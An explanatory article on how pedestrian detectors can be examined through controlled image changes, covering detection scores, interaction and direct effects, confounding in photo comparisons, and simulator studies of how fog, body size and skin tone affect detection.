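# Explaining pedestrian detectors by controlled changes to their input images

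## How changing an image can explain a detection

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes an image and returns rectangular boxes around the people it finds. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles rely on such programs to avoid hitting people. Most current detectors are deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on labelled images rather than from hand-written rules. Their output includes no reasons, so when a detector gives a person a score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, an engineer cannot tell from the output whether the fog, the person's height or the dark coat lowered the score.

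One way to test whether fog affected a detection is to remove the fog from the image, leave everything else unchanged, run the detector again and compare the results. Researchers make such changes by using driving simulators or image generators, pasting people into other scenes, or covering parts of the body. These techniques differ a good deal, but they use the same arithmetic and are prone to most of the same errors.

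### What a detector returns

For each image, the network usually proposes far more boxes than there are people. Each box has a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the program discards every box below it. Several boxes around the same person often remain. Most detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which *YOLO26* (2026) describes as keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting the others that overlap it by more than a set amount.

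The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes that coincide exactly have an IoU of 1. Shifting one of them sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU to 0.5.

Removing duplicates can affect the results of an experiment when two people stand close together. If an edit raises one person's score, the program may delete the other person's box as a duplicate, even though that person hasn't changed. Some recent detectors skip this step. The default version of the detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) gives one box per object directly, with at most 300 boxes per image.

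A person counts as found if a surviving person box overlaps their true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The true box comes from a human annotator or, in synthetic images, from the simulator. The miss rate is the share of people the detector fails to find, and it depends heavily on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on photographs of European streets with 194,909 labelled pedestrians. One detector, YOLOv12-S, missed 5.9% of the people at a threshold of 0, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75.

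There is also no natural threshold to use. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors, eleven runs for each of four designs. For each detector, they looked for the highest threshold that still minimized misses of clearly visible, nearby people. That threshold varied greatly between runs of the same design, which differed only in their random starting values. Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one nearby person even at a threshold of 0.01.

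### One number for one person

Since a miss is a yes-or-no matter that hangs on the threshold, an experimenter wants something finer. The target response is a single number for how strongly the detector finds one given person:

f(x) = max over person boxes b of IoU(b, b0) × s

Here x is the image, b0 is the box of the person in question, and s is the confidence score of box b. If one box overlaps b0 with an IoU of 0.9 and has a score of 0.8, the product of the two is 0.72. A second box with an IoU of 0.6 and a score of 0.95 gives 0.57, so f(x) is the larger product, 0.72. If the detector returns no person box, f(x) is 0.

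Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* to score images with randomly covered regions. They multiplied the terms so that a low value in any one of them would make the whole product low. They took the maximum because a detector's boxes shift when the image changes, and no particular box belongs to the person in advance. Florez-Zela (2026) used the form above, restricted to person boxes, in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*. He set the confidence threshold at 0.001, far below a normal operating value, because a higher one would have removed the weak detections he wanted to study.

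A response of 0.45 can mean a well-placed box with a score of 0.5 or a badly placed one with a score of 0.9, so recording the IoU and the score separately is useful. In a crowd, the box with the highest response may be a detection of a neighbouring pedestrian.

The experimenter also has to update the box b0 to fit the person after the edit. Suppose the edit replaces a 1.7-metre adult with a 1.1-metre child of the same proportions, but b0 still fits the adult. Even a perfect box around the child then has an IoU of only about 0.42 with b0, which would wrongly look like a sharp drop in detection quality.

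### The effect of an edit

A controlled edit changes one chosen property of an image and keeps everything else as it was. Its effect on a single scene is

f(edited) − f(original)

A negative value means that the edit weakened the detection. Both images show the same street, light and person apart from the edit, so anything that makes detection on that street easy or hard in general affects both terms of the subtraction.

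One scene is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats the edit over many scenes and averages the differences. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) formalize this for image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a whole image. They define the effect of a property as the expected output when someone sets the property to "present", minus the expected output when someone sets it to "absent". The effect of intervening in this way can differ a lot from what one finds in images that happened to have the property.

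A mean effect can hide large differences between scenes, so it should be reported with the spread of the effects or, better, the full list. For example, a mean of −0.05 over ten scenes could come from the response falling by 0.05 in every scene, which would rarely matter. It could also come from the response falling by 0.50 in one scene and staying the same in the other nine, and an engineer should then examine that one scene. An edit that raises the response in half the scenes and lowers it equally in the other half has a mean effect of zero but may still be important.

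A change in response also doesn't always cause a miss. With a threshold of 0.5 and a well-placed box, the detector still finds a person when its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but misses them when it falls only from 0.51 to 0.49. Reporting only responses can therefore exaggerate the danger of an edit, while reporting only misses can overlook a property that lowers confidence almost to the threshold. The second problem also affects comparisons between groups. In the work of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the larger detector YOLOv12-X missed people with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart, by 4.6 percentage points at a threshold of 0 and by 15.7 points at 0.75.

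### Two changes at once

The effect of one property can depend on another. For example, a person may be tall or short, and the air clear or foggy, with the scene otherwise the same. The four responses below are invented for illustration. For simplicity, every box fits perfectly, so the response equals the confidence score.

| | Clear air | Fog | Effect of fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall person | 0.92 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
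| Short person | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Effect of being short | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.23 (interaction) |

In clear air, the effect of being short is 0.80 − 0.92 = −0.12. In fog it is 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35, almost three times as large. The difference between these two effects, −0.35 − (−0.12) = −0.23, is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of height depends on the weather. Working along the rows gives the same figure, since the effect of fog is 0.23 more negative for the short person than for the tall one.

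Suppose the experimenter had started with the tall person in clear air and changed only one factor at a time. That would give three images and two effects, −0.12 for height and −0.22 for fog. Adding these effects to the starting response gives a forecast of 0.92 − 0.12 − 0.22 = 0.58 for a short person in fog, which is above the detection threshold of 0.5. The actual response is 0.35, so the detector misses the person. The experimenter could discover this only by testing the fourth image, which combines both changes.

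The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. As a ratio, the response to the short person is 87% of the response to the tall person in clear air and 50% in fog. The conclusion therefore holds here, but it might not with weaker effects. Printing all four numbers is safest.

The number of images needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of factors. Two factors with two values each need four images per scene, five factors need 32, and ten need 1,024. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, call this a "combinatorial explosion". Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they can miss failures of this kind in the combinations they leave out.

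### Why not simply compare photographs?

Many studies sort the people in existing photographs into groups and compare miss rates. This is far easier than making controlled changes to images, and the results are useful as warnings about who is at risk, but they are weaker as explanations of why a detector misses someone.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate, averaged over eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25, was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together. Leg position may well be the cause, but people with their legs together are mostly standing still, and people who stand still may also be the ones who wait in groups or behind parked cars. A property that varies with the one under study and can produce the same difference in results is called a confounder. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested one possible confounder, size in the image, by repeating the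 analysis on people taller than 110 pixels. The average gap for leg position changed by only 0.11 percentage points, so small figures are unlikely to explain it, but the other possible confounders remain.

Gannamaneni and colleagues go further and pair people who are alike in the other recorded properties, but the people in a pair can still differ in unrecorded ones.

Goyal and colleagues used a case with a known answer to test how much a plain comparison of images can misstate the effect of colour. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, in images where 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red and the rest were green. Recolouring the bars left the network's output unchanged, so the true effect of colour was 0.00. Comparing red images with green ones gave an effect of 0.21, because red bars were more often horizontal. With a 99-to-1 split,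 the network depended on colour, and the true effect was 0.58, but the plain comparison gave 1.00.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case with programs that classify faces as male or female. An earlier study had used portraits of members of parliament, in which very few men have long hair and almost no light-skinned women have short hair. Comparing photographs pointed to gender and skin colour as sources of error. When Balakrishnan and colleagues varied the attributes separately in synthetic faces, they found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair, so an engineer who relied on the photographs would have collected the wrong training data.

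### Total and direct effects

Even a well-controlled experiment can have more than one interpretation. If a detector responds less to a short person than to a tall one at the same distance, the cause could be the person's height or their size in the image, since the shorter person covers fewer pixels.

Both descriptions can be right. The total effect of height is the whole change in response when a short person stands where the tall one stood, including any change caused by the smaller image. The direct effect is the change that remains when the experimenter holds a stated intermediate property fixed, here the size in pixels. One way to hold it fixed is to move the short person towards the camera until both figures are equally tall in the image. In the invented clear-air example, suppose this move raises the short person's response from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the tall person.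 The total effect is then −0.12 and the direct effect −0.02, so most of the disadvantage of being short came from covering fewer pixels.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) defines the controlled direct effect as the difference between two outcomes when the intermediate variable is set to the same value in both. He points out that in nonlinear systems this effect generally depends on the value chosen. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the direct effect of height may differ between figures held at 60 pixels tall and figures held at 300 pixels tall. A study should therefore state the size it used.

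Pearl also defines a version that holds the intermediate variable at whatever value it would have had without the change. This is hard to measure in medicine, because it requires observing the same patient with and without the treatment. The measurement is easier with a detector whose parameters are fixed, because the experimenter can run it on the same scene as often as necessary and give each short figure exactly the pixel height that the tall figure had there.

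Holding one thing fixed can change another. Moving a smaller person closer to the camera keeps their size in the image fixed, but in fog it also leaves less fog in front of them, so a comparison that works in clear air mixes two changes. Which effect to report depends on the purpose. Someone asking whether children are in more danger from a vehicle needs the total effect, which includes the effect of a child's smaller size. Someone who suspects that the detector responds differently to a child's proportions needs the direct effect.

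### Four conditions for blaming a property

Subtracting two responses always produces a number. To attribute that number to the property in the experiment's title, four things should hold.

1. Only the intended property changed. This is easy to demand and hard to guarantee. An image generator that adds fog may also blur a handbag out of existence. Goyal and colleagues note that changing one property alone can even be impossible, when two properties exclude each other. Human checks help. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people annotate every synthetic face, so that they could account for attributes that had shifted along with the intended one. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) uses a set of synthetic faces with nine human annotations per attribute for each image, collected to confirm that the edit had worked and that the face still looked like the same person.

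2. The edited image resembles something a camera could record. A detector trained on ordinary photographs may respond oddly to a black patch over someone's legs because black patches are strange, whatever the legs contribute. Florez-Zela warns of this for saliency maps from masking, which are heat maps of the regions that seem to matter for a detection. Compositing, which joins a cut-out person to a separate background, can leave visible edges or the wrong light.

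3. A null edit has little effect. A null edit goes through the whole editing process but changes nothing of interest: the experimenter cuts the person out and pastes them back in the same place, or has the generator redraw the scene as it was. If that alone lowers the response by 0.10, a drop of 0.12 after adding a bag is poor evidence about bags. Goyal and colleagues ran a related check on images of coloured digits. They gave each image a random dummy property that should not matter, and their method estimated its effect at 0.003. They add a caution that applies to null edits as well: failing such a test suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, while passing does not prove it right. The process may be harmless when it changes nothing and still do damage when it adds fog.

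4. The result repeats over scenes and detectors. One street may have an unlucky background, and one trained network may have quirks that a second training run would not reproduce, as the scattered thresholds of Feifel and colleagues suggest. Repetition also separates the direction of an effect from its size. All eight detectors of Khoshkdahan and colleagues missed people with their legs together more often, but at a threshold of 0.25 the gap was 2.9 percentage points for one (F2DNet) and 12.1 for another (YOLOv12-X). "Detectors do worse on such people" is a fair summary of those photographs. A single figure for how much worse would not be.

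Experiments rarely meet all four conditions equally well. For instance, a simulator gives excellent control over what changes, but its images look less like photographs.

### What sort of explanation this is

The method treats the detector as a black box, needing only the input image and the boxes the detector outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues could therefore apply the same procedure to detectors of quite different design, and it would also work on a commercial product whose internals are secret. The method explains how the output depends on the input. For example, it can show that adding a given amount of fog lowers a particular detector's response by a certain amount in the scenes tested, and by more if the person is short. Goyal and colleagues count such an effect as an explanation in its own right. They seem right for many practical purposes, since an engineer can use it to decide which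 conditions to avoid or test further.

Changing the image does not explain the computation inside the network. The four numbers in the table would be the same whether the network lost the short person's outline early on, when it shrinks the image, or picked up the outline but gave it little weight because the training images contained few short people in fog. These two faults need different repairs, and telling them apart requires looking at the network's internal activity or retraining it on different data and testing it again.

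## Body size and fog in a driving simulator

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) ran a real experiment that closely resembles the invented table of tall and short people in clear air and fog. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, they varied the body size of simulated pedestrians and the density of the fog, and measured how well a detector found the pedestrians. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that lets the experimenter choose the weather, streets and people. They turned to it after their tests on photographs had given contradictory results.

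### A reversal in the photographs

The photographs came from FACET, a collection of 32,000 images with about 50,000 labelled people. The labels include each person's perceived skin tone on a ten-step scale. The detector was DETR, which uses a transformer, a kind of network that can use any part of an image when processing any other part. It was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs containing 262,465 labelled people.

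Across all of FACET, DETR generally found people with lighter skin more often and with higher confidence. Light tones are much more common in FACET, so Pathiraja and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 random images for each tone. DETR still tended to find lighter-skinned people more often, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

They also wanted to count false alarms, but a false alarm, such as a box around a lamp post, has no skin tone. If an image showed both light-skinned and dark-skinned people, they could not assign the false alarm to either group. They therefore kept only the images in which all labelled people had the same skin tone. In this smaller set, DETR did better on people with darker skin by every measure except the confidence of its correct detections.

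Both tests used the same detector, and the people in the remaining images were the same too. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that in mixed scenes the detector's boxes and confidence scores are spread unevenly over the groups. The filter may also have affected the results. Suppose 20% of people have one tone and 5% have another, and people appear together at random. Lone figures with the rarer tone are then a quarter as common as those with the other tone, but groups of three who all share the rarer tone are only 1/64 as common. The filter would leave the rarer tone with a higher share of lone figures, who are easier to find than people in a group. The photographs don't show which explanation is right. A simulator avoids the problem because the experimenter can give everyone in town the same appearance.

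### One pedestrian type and one kind of weather

In each run, Pathiraja and colleagues filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian and used one weather setting. A car on autopilot drove around and recorded an image every five seconds, which gave about 1,000 images a run. They used ten pedestrian types that varied in gender, body size and skin tone, and set the fog to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the simulator's scale. Fixed random seeds kept the movements of cars and people nearly the same from run to run.

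A second virtual camera recorded which pixels belonged to people, and the true boxes came from these pixels. A pedestrian hidden behind a building therefore got no box and couldn't count as a miss. Using only one pedestrian type per run also removed the ambiguity about which type a false alarm belonged to.

The main measure was mean average recall. Recall is the share of people the detector finds, or 100% minus the miss rate. It is averaged over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so a loosely fitting box gets only partial credit. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.72 passes five of the ten thresholds.

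The table gives the gaps that Pathiraja and colleagues found, in points of mean average recall.

| Fog | Largest gap, body size | Smallest gap, body size | Largest gap, gender | Smallest gap, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 0.22 | 4.71 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 0.28 | 2.73 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 0.08 | 2.42 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 0.03 | 1.43 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 0.07 | 2.27 | 0.29 |

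The figure of 9.45 is the gap between the most unequal pair of child and adult pedestrian types, not the difference between the average child and the average adult. Each body-size group contained three types, and another pair differed by only 0.22. The table must compare individual types because it shows both a largest and a smallest gap for gender, and two gender groups have only one difference between their averages.

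The gender column gives a rough idea of how much types can differ for reasons that have little to do with the property under study. Pathiraja and colleagues concluded that gender made little difference, yet two types in that comparison differed by 4.71 points in clear air. A gap of 9.45 points is about twice that, and the small figures did worse on average at every fog level, so body size probably has an effect, though its magnitude is much less certain.

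Skin tone also had little effect in CARLA, where the pedestrians wore similar clothes that left only their faces and hands bare. Heat maps of the regions DETR used covered the whole person, so Pathiraja and colleagues speculate that bare skin matters little to this detector. But they had only one pedestrian type for each skin tone, so other differences between the types could have hidden an effect or produced one.

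### Body height and height in pixels

The previous section separated body height from size in the image. A simple formula relates the two:

pixel height = focal length × body height / distance

The focal length is in pixels, and the body height and distance are in metres. The formula follows from similar triangles. The rays from a person's head and feet cross at the lens, so the ratio of image height to focal length equals the ratio of body height to distance.

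With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres is 60 pixels tall in the image. A 1.8-metre adult is 90 pixels tall at 20 metres and 60 pixels tall at 30 metres. Comparing the child and adult at the same distance therefore tests something different from comparing them at the same height in pixels.

| Child, 1.2 m | Adult, 1.8 m | What the difference in response measures |
|---|---|---|
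| 20 m away, 60 pixels | 20 m away, 90 pixels | Total effect of height at 20 m |
| 20 m away, 60 pixels | 30 m away, 60 pixels | Direct effect at 60 pixels |
| 13.3 m away, 90 pixels | 20 m away, 90 pixels | Direct effect at 90 pixels |

The gaps between small and large figures in CARLA are close to a total effect of body size, because both walked the same streets and the car met them at whatever distances arose. This effect also includes concealment, since a parked car that hides an adult to the waist may hide a child to the neck.

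Pathiraja and colleagues also reported that the difference between body sizes disappeared close to the car. However, they sorted people into "closer", "midway" and "farther" by the area of their boxes, using COCO's size classes, rather than by distance. The class of large boxes starts at 96 × 96 pixels. If a person's box is 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, that means a height of about 150 pixels, which the adult in the example reaches at 12 metres and the child at 8. The "closer" class therefore compares people who are all large in the image, with the children standing nearer. This makes the finding more relevant to the direct effect, which it suggests is small for large figures. It doesn't show that a child and an adult who are both 10 metres away are equally easy to find.

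The measure is also limited because it averages the confidence of correct detections, which leaves out everyone the detector missed. If a detector finds all of ten adults and five of ten children, each with a confidence of 0.9, the two averages are equal even though the detector missed half the children. The average can even be higher for the group that the detector misses more often, because the hardest cases are left out. Pathiraja and colleagues do note that DETR identified larger figures accurately but with relatively low confidence.

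If a child is placed closer to the camera than an adult so that both have the same height in pixels, there is less fog in front of the child. In uniform fog, the share of a person's light that reaches the camera directly is exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β describes the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, 55% of the light arrives directly from a child at 20 metres and 41% from an adult at 30 metres.

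A simulator offers two ways around this. The experimenter can leave both figures at 20 metres and raise the focal length to 1,500 pixels for the child's image, so that the child measures 90 pixels like the adult, but this also magnifies the background. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the adult at 30 metres and thin the fog to 0.02 per metre for that image, so that 55% of the light from each figure reaches the camera, but the background then looks clearer behind the adult. If the two comparisons agree, the remaining differences in background probably matter little.

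Pedestrians are normally only a small number of pixels tall at the distances where braking has to begin. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of road images, cites a requirement that a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h detect pedestrians at 50 metres or more. At 50 metres, a child about one metre tall would be only 16.5 pixels tall on one of the sensors it considers and 23.3 on another.

Bad weather can also increase the distance at which a detector must detect a pedestrian. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. For the camera in the example, the 1.2-metre child is 46 pixels tall at 26 metres and 24 pixels tall at 51 metres. Rain can therefore make a child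 harder to detect in time even if it doesn't blur the image.

### Why the gap can shrink in fog

The largest gap between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 4.95 in the densest fog. In the previous section's invented table, fog instead increased the disadvantage of short people. The smaller gap here does not show that fog helps children or that the detector treats people more fairly in it.

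A simple model shows how fog can shrink the gap in detection between adults and children. Suppose a detector finds everyone at least 30 pixels tall and nobody smaller. With the same camera as before, it finds adults up to 60 metres away and children up to 40 metres away. If people are spread evenly between 0 and 80 metres, it finds 75% of the adults and 50% of the children, a gap of 25 percentage points. Fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres lowers the adults' share to 62.5% and leaves the children's at 50%, which halves the gap. If the fog hides everything beyond 30 metres, the detector finds 37.5% of both groups and the gap is zero. The gap closes because adults lose the advantage of being detectable from further away, and at no stage does the detector find more children.

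The CARLA figures look like a general narrowing of this sort. Between 0 and 100% fog, the largest gap for body size shrank to 52% of its original value, and the largest gap for gender shrank to 48%. If fog had acted specifically on the disadvantage of small bodies, we wouldn't expect the two gaps to shrink by such similar proportions. Both gaps also rise between 75 and 100% fog, but this may be noise, since the maximum over a few pairs is less stable than an average. The drop in the body-size gap from 9.45 to 4.95 isn't strictly an interaction, because the most unequal pair in fog may not be the most unequal pair in clear air.

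The choice of measure can reverse the trend. In *RESFL*, Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025) ran a fog test in CARLA with the same five steps and a modified YOLOv8 detector. They studied federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their images, and compared groups by skin tone, not body size. As the fog rose from 0 to 100%, their detector's mean average precision, a common summary of detection quality, fell from 0.46 to 0.17, while their score for inequality between groups rose from 0.24 to 0.50.

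This score is the average of two numbers. One is the difference between groups in the share of people found, and the other is how far the ratio of the worst group's share to the best group's is from 1. The score can rise even when the difference shrinks. Suppose the detector finds 80% of one group and 70% of another in clear air, and 20% and 12% in fog. The difference falls from 10 points to 8, but the ratio falls from 0.875 to 0.6, so the score rises from about 0.11 to 0.24. Wasif and colleagues also had 7,800 test images for 13 weather settings and ten skin tones, or about 60 images for each combination if they were evenly divided. With ten groups that small, the gap between the best and worst can be large by chance.

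### Children in photographs

Street photographs show a much larger disadvantage for children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images with 19,524 labelled adults and 591 labelled children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. They report the children's miss rate as 20.14% higher, which is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, it was 85% higher.

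How the detectors compare depends on whether the gap between children and adults is measured as a difference or a ratio. Faster R-CNN missed 5.24% of the adults and 26.06% of the children, and PRNet missed 44.69% and 61.25%. The differences are fairly similar, at 20.8 and 16.6 percentage points, but Faster R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults and PRNet only 1.4 times as often. Faster R-CNN still detected far more of the children than PRNet did.

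Li and colleagues also sorted the images by time of day and weather.

| Images | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 | 1.85 |
| Day | 18.80% | 41.25% | 22.45 | 2.19 |
| Night | 37.72% | 63.20% | 25.48 | 1.68 |
| No rain | 17.92% | 39.20% | 21.28 | 2.19 |
| Rain | 29.05% | 50.63% | 21.57 | 1.74 |

The gap for all images is smaller than the gap in either day or night images. The averages imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children were in night images, where the detectors miss more people of every age. Combining day and night images therefore raises the adults' miss rate more than the children's. Time of day is a confounder that hides part of the children's disadvantage.

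Unlike fog in CARLA, darkness and rain raised the miss rates without shrinking the gap in percentage points. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, which excluded most of the distant people whom fog hides first. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of only 20 children, so the rain results are also uncertain. Li and colleagues report that three of the eight detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain, but a sample that small could easily fail to reveal one.

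An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), found a smaller difference. It compared the results of 33 detection methods, most of them older than today's deep networks, on 589 labelled people, about 40 of whom (7%) were children. Twenty-seven of the methods, including the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. The average gap in miss rate was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 percentage points (misreported in the paper as "0.04 percentage points"), and children's miss rates were about 1.3 times those of adults. With so few children, the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

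Both studies point to small boxes as a likely cause. Li and colleagues show that the children and the undetected people in their images both tended to have smaller boxes. This fits the explanation, but the comparison doesn't hold size fixed. A stronger check would compare children and adults of equal pixel height, much as Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their leg-position test on larger figures.

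Brandão adds that children are rarer in training images and more varied in posture, since they run, play and bend down. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors' miss rate was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and the difference grew slightly when they left out small figures. If children and adults tend to stand or move differently in photographs, some of the apparent effect of age may come from pose.

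### What the simulation leaves open

CARLA removes several of these problems, because the experimenter can send children and adults down the same streets at the same time of day. But child models differ from adult models in more than height. They have larger heads in proportion to their bodies, and their clothes, hair and walk may differ too. Pathiraja and colleagues chose figures in similar clothes, which removes one of these differences. To isolate height, an experimenter could shrink an adult model to 1.2 metres and test it beside the child model. Any difference in detection between the two would then come from proportions, clothing or movement. However, CARLA had only about 50 pedestrian models, and Pathiraja and colleagues found them hard to customize. Matching the available models on properties other than height is a partial substitute.

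Three pedestrian models per group is also too few to generalize from with much confidence. Running the car for longer gives a more precise result for those three, but doesn't show how well a fourth child model would be detected, so the sample size for a claim about children is the number of child models rather than the thousands of images.

The weather settings also need checking. Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that adding clouds in CARLA darkens the sky but brightens the scene, so they considered the setting less useful for comparing groups. A drop in recall under added clouds could come from the brighter street, the darker sky or both. Fog is set as a percentage rather than as a visibility in metres, so an engineer can't match it to a weather report without measuring how quickly contrast fades with distance in the rendered images.

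### Newer detectors and another simulator

Pathiraja and colleagues tested only DETR, and other detectors may lose more or less accuracy in bad weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained DETR, Faster R-CNN and three YOLO models on clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. DETR was the least robust, keeping on average 69% of its clear-weather score. That figure covers cars, buses and trucks as well as people. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different datasets, so differences in streets and cameras may account for some of the loss. Even so, the ranking suggests that DETR's losses in fog may not be typical.

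Vassilev and colleagues used CARLA to test newer detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and a faster version of DETR. Fog and a low sun harmed detection most, and the harm grew with distance. The target was a stop sign, so body shape, clothing and movement did not affect the comparison. The result supports the importance of distance in fog, but it is not evidence about whether detectors do worse on children than on adults.

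Foszner, Szczęsna and colleagues used a different simulator for *CrowdSim2* (2023). They built street scenes with the Unity graphics engine and set the weather to sun, rain, fog or snow. They ran four YOLO models, all trained on COCO, and measured average precision, which combines the share of people found with the share of boxes that are correct. The models did slightly better at finding people in sun than in rain, fog or snow. The smallest model, YOLO5s, had the lowest result, about 0.19 in fog. Bad weather lowered the results more for cars than for people, and crowded scenes lowered them for both.

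The direction of the effect agrees with the CARLA experiments, but the design is less strict. Foszner and colleagues recorded 2,899 clips in sun and 1,653 in fog, so at least 1,246 of the sunny clips have no matching clip in fog. If the sunny clips also showed fewer people, some of the apparent effect of fog would come from crowding. Rendering each clip four times, with the same people on the same paths and only the weather changed, would rule this out and make it possible to subtract the results scene by scene.

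## Matching simulated pedestrians to find the real cause

Rendering every scene again with one thing changed takes a lot of computing time. Searching existing images for pedestrians who differ in only one property takes less. This search requires a detailed record of each pedestrian, which the CARLA simulator did not originally provide. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) modified CARLA to produce these records.

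### A record for every pedestrian

CARLA's standard output showed which pixels belonged to pedestrians, but not which pedestrian each pixel belonged to. The new virtual sensor traces 200,000 rays from the car into the scene, up to 200 metres, and records which pedestrians they hit. It then looks up each pedestrian's 3D model, which has a fixed body and clothes, and stores the pedestrian's position, age group, gender, skin colour, and shirt and trouser colours. It saves the sun's angle and the fog density in the same file. The rays can miss a person with only a few visible pixels, so that person is not recorded.

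Gannamaneni and colleagues drove a car through a small simulated town with 150 pedestrians and trained a network called DeepLabv3+ on 7,394 of the images. DeepLabv3+ labels every pixel with one of 23 classes, such as "pedestrian". Unlike the detectors discussed so far, it draws no boxes, so it gives no confidence score for a person. To measure how well it found each person, they calculated the IoU between the predicted and true pedestrian pixels within the rectangle around that person. If two people overlap in the rectangle, the pixels of one can distort the result for the other.

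They then placed each of CARLA's 26 pedestrian models, 20 adults and six children, at the same spot 12 metres in front of the car and varied only the pedestrian's orientation. The IoU still differed between pedestrian models. Most of the white-skinned models had a lower IoU than the brown and tanned ones.

Swapping one pedestrian model for another is a controlled edit, but it changes the body, hair, clothes and skin together. The test therefore shows that some figures were harder for the network than others, but not that skin colour was the reason. Age is also hard to isolate because the child models are about half as tall as the adults, and Gannamaneni and colleagues attribute most of the apparent effect of age to size.

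The training counts don't support the idea that the network does worst on the pedestrian models it saw least often. It did about as well on model 8 as on model 26, although model 8 appeared far less often. It did worse on model 12, a child, which appeared about as often as model 26. Surroundings also seem to matter. When the experimenters moved a single model around the scene, its IoU fell on the grass to the right of the road, and pedestrians in the training images were mostly on pavements and crossings.

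The network's training data contained no night scenes, and every pedestrian model scored lower in a night version of the test. The IoU of the child models stayed below 5%. Model 15 had scored well by day, but its score fell more than those of models 4 and 26, so the effect of darkness depended on the pedestrian model.

### From a plain difference to a matched one

In ordinary traffic scenes, one 3D model may happen to appear far away or behind parked cars more often than another. In 2023 Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a 3D model's low average IoU was due to the model itself or to the harder conditions it appeared in. After some exclusions, the 7,394 training images gave them 24,424 entries, each with one pedestrian's IoU and recorded properties.

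For two groups X and Y, each made up of all the entries for one 3D model, the plain difference is

Δ_plain = mean IoU of X − mean IoU of Y

The matched difference takes four steps.

1. Take the smaller of the two groups.
2. Pair each of its members with the most similar member of the other group. Similarity depends on five properties: distance from the car, the share of the body that is visible, the number of pixels, the area of the box around the person, and the position of the box's left edge. Each property is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
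3. Drop every pair whose members are more than 0.2 apart.
4. Average the differences in IoU over the pairs that remain.

The gap between two pedestrians x and y is the ordinary straight-line distance in five dimensions:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²]

With P(x) as the IoU of pedestrian x, the matched difference is then

Δ_matched = mean of P(x) − P(y) over all pairs with d(x, y) ≤ 0.2

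Suppose two pedestrians differ by 0.1 in distance, 0.1 in visibility, 0.05 in pixel count, 0.05 in box area and 0.1 in position. The squares add up to 0.035, so d is 0.19 and the pair stays in. If the difference in position were 0.2, d would be 0.25 and the pair would drop out.

The method only works if pedestrians who are similar in these properties also tend to have a similar IoU. To check this, Gannamaneni and colleagues paired pedestrians from the whole dataset. Between random pairs, the difference in IoU had a standard deviation of 0.35. Matching on a single property lowered this by up to 13%, to about 0.30, and matching on more properties lowered it further, with diminishing returns. Individual pairs therefore remain noisy, and only the average over many pairs is informative.

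They also paired the members of X and Y at random, which serves a similar purpose to a null edit. In all eight comparisons, the result was within about 0.01 of the plain difference. Pairing alone therefore changes little, and any larger shift comes from choosing similar people.

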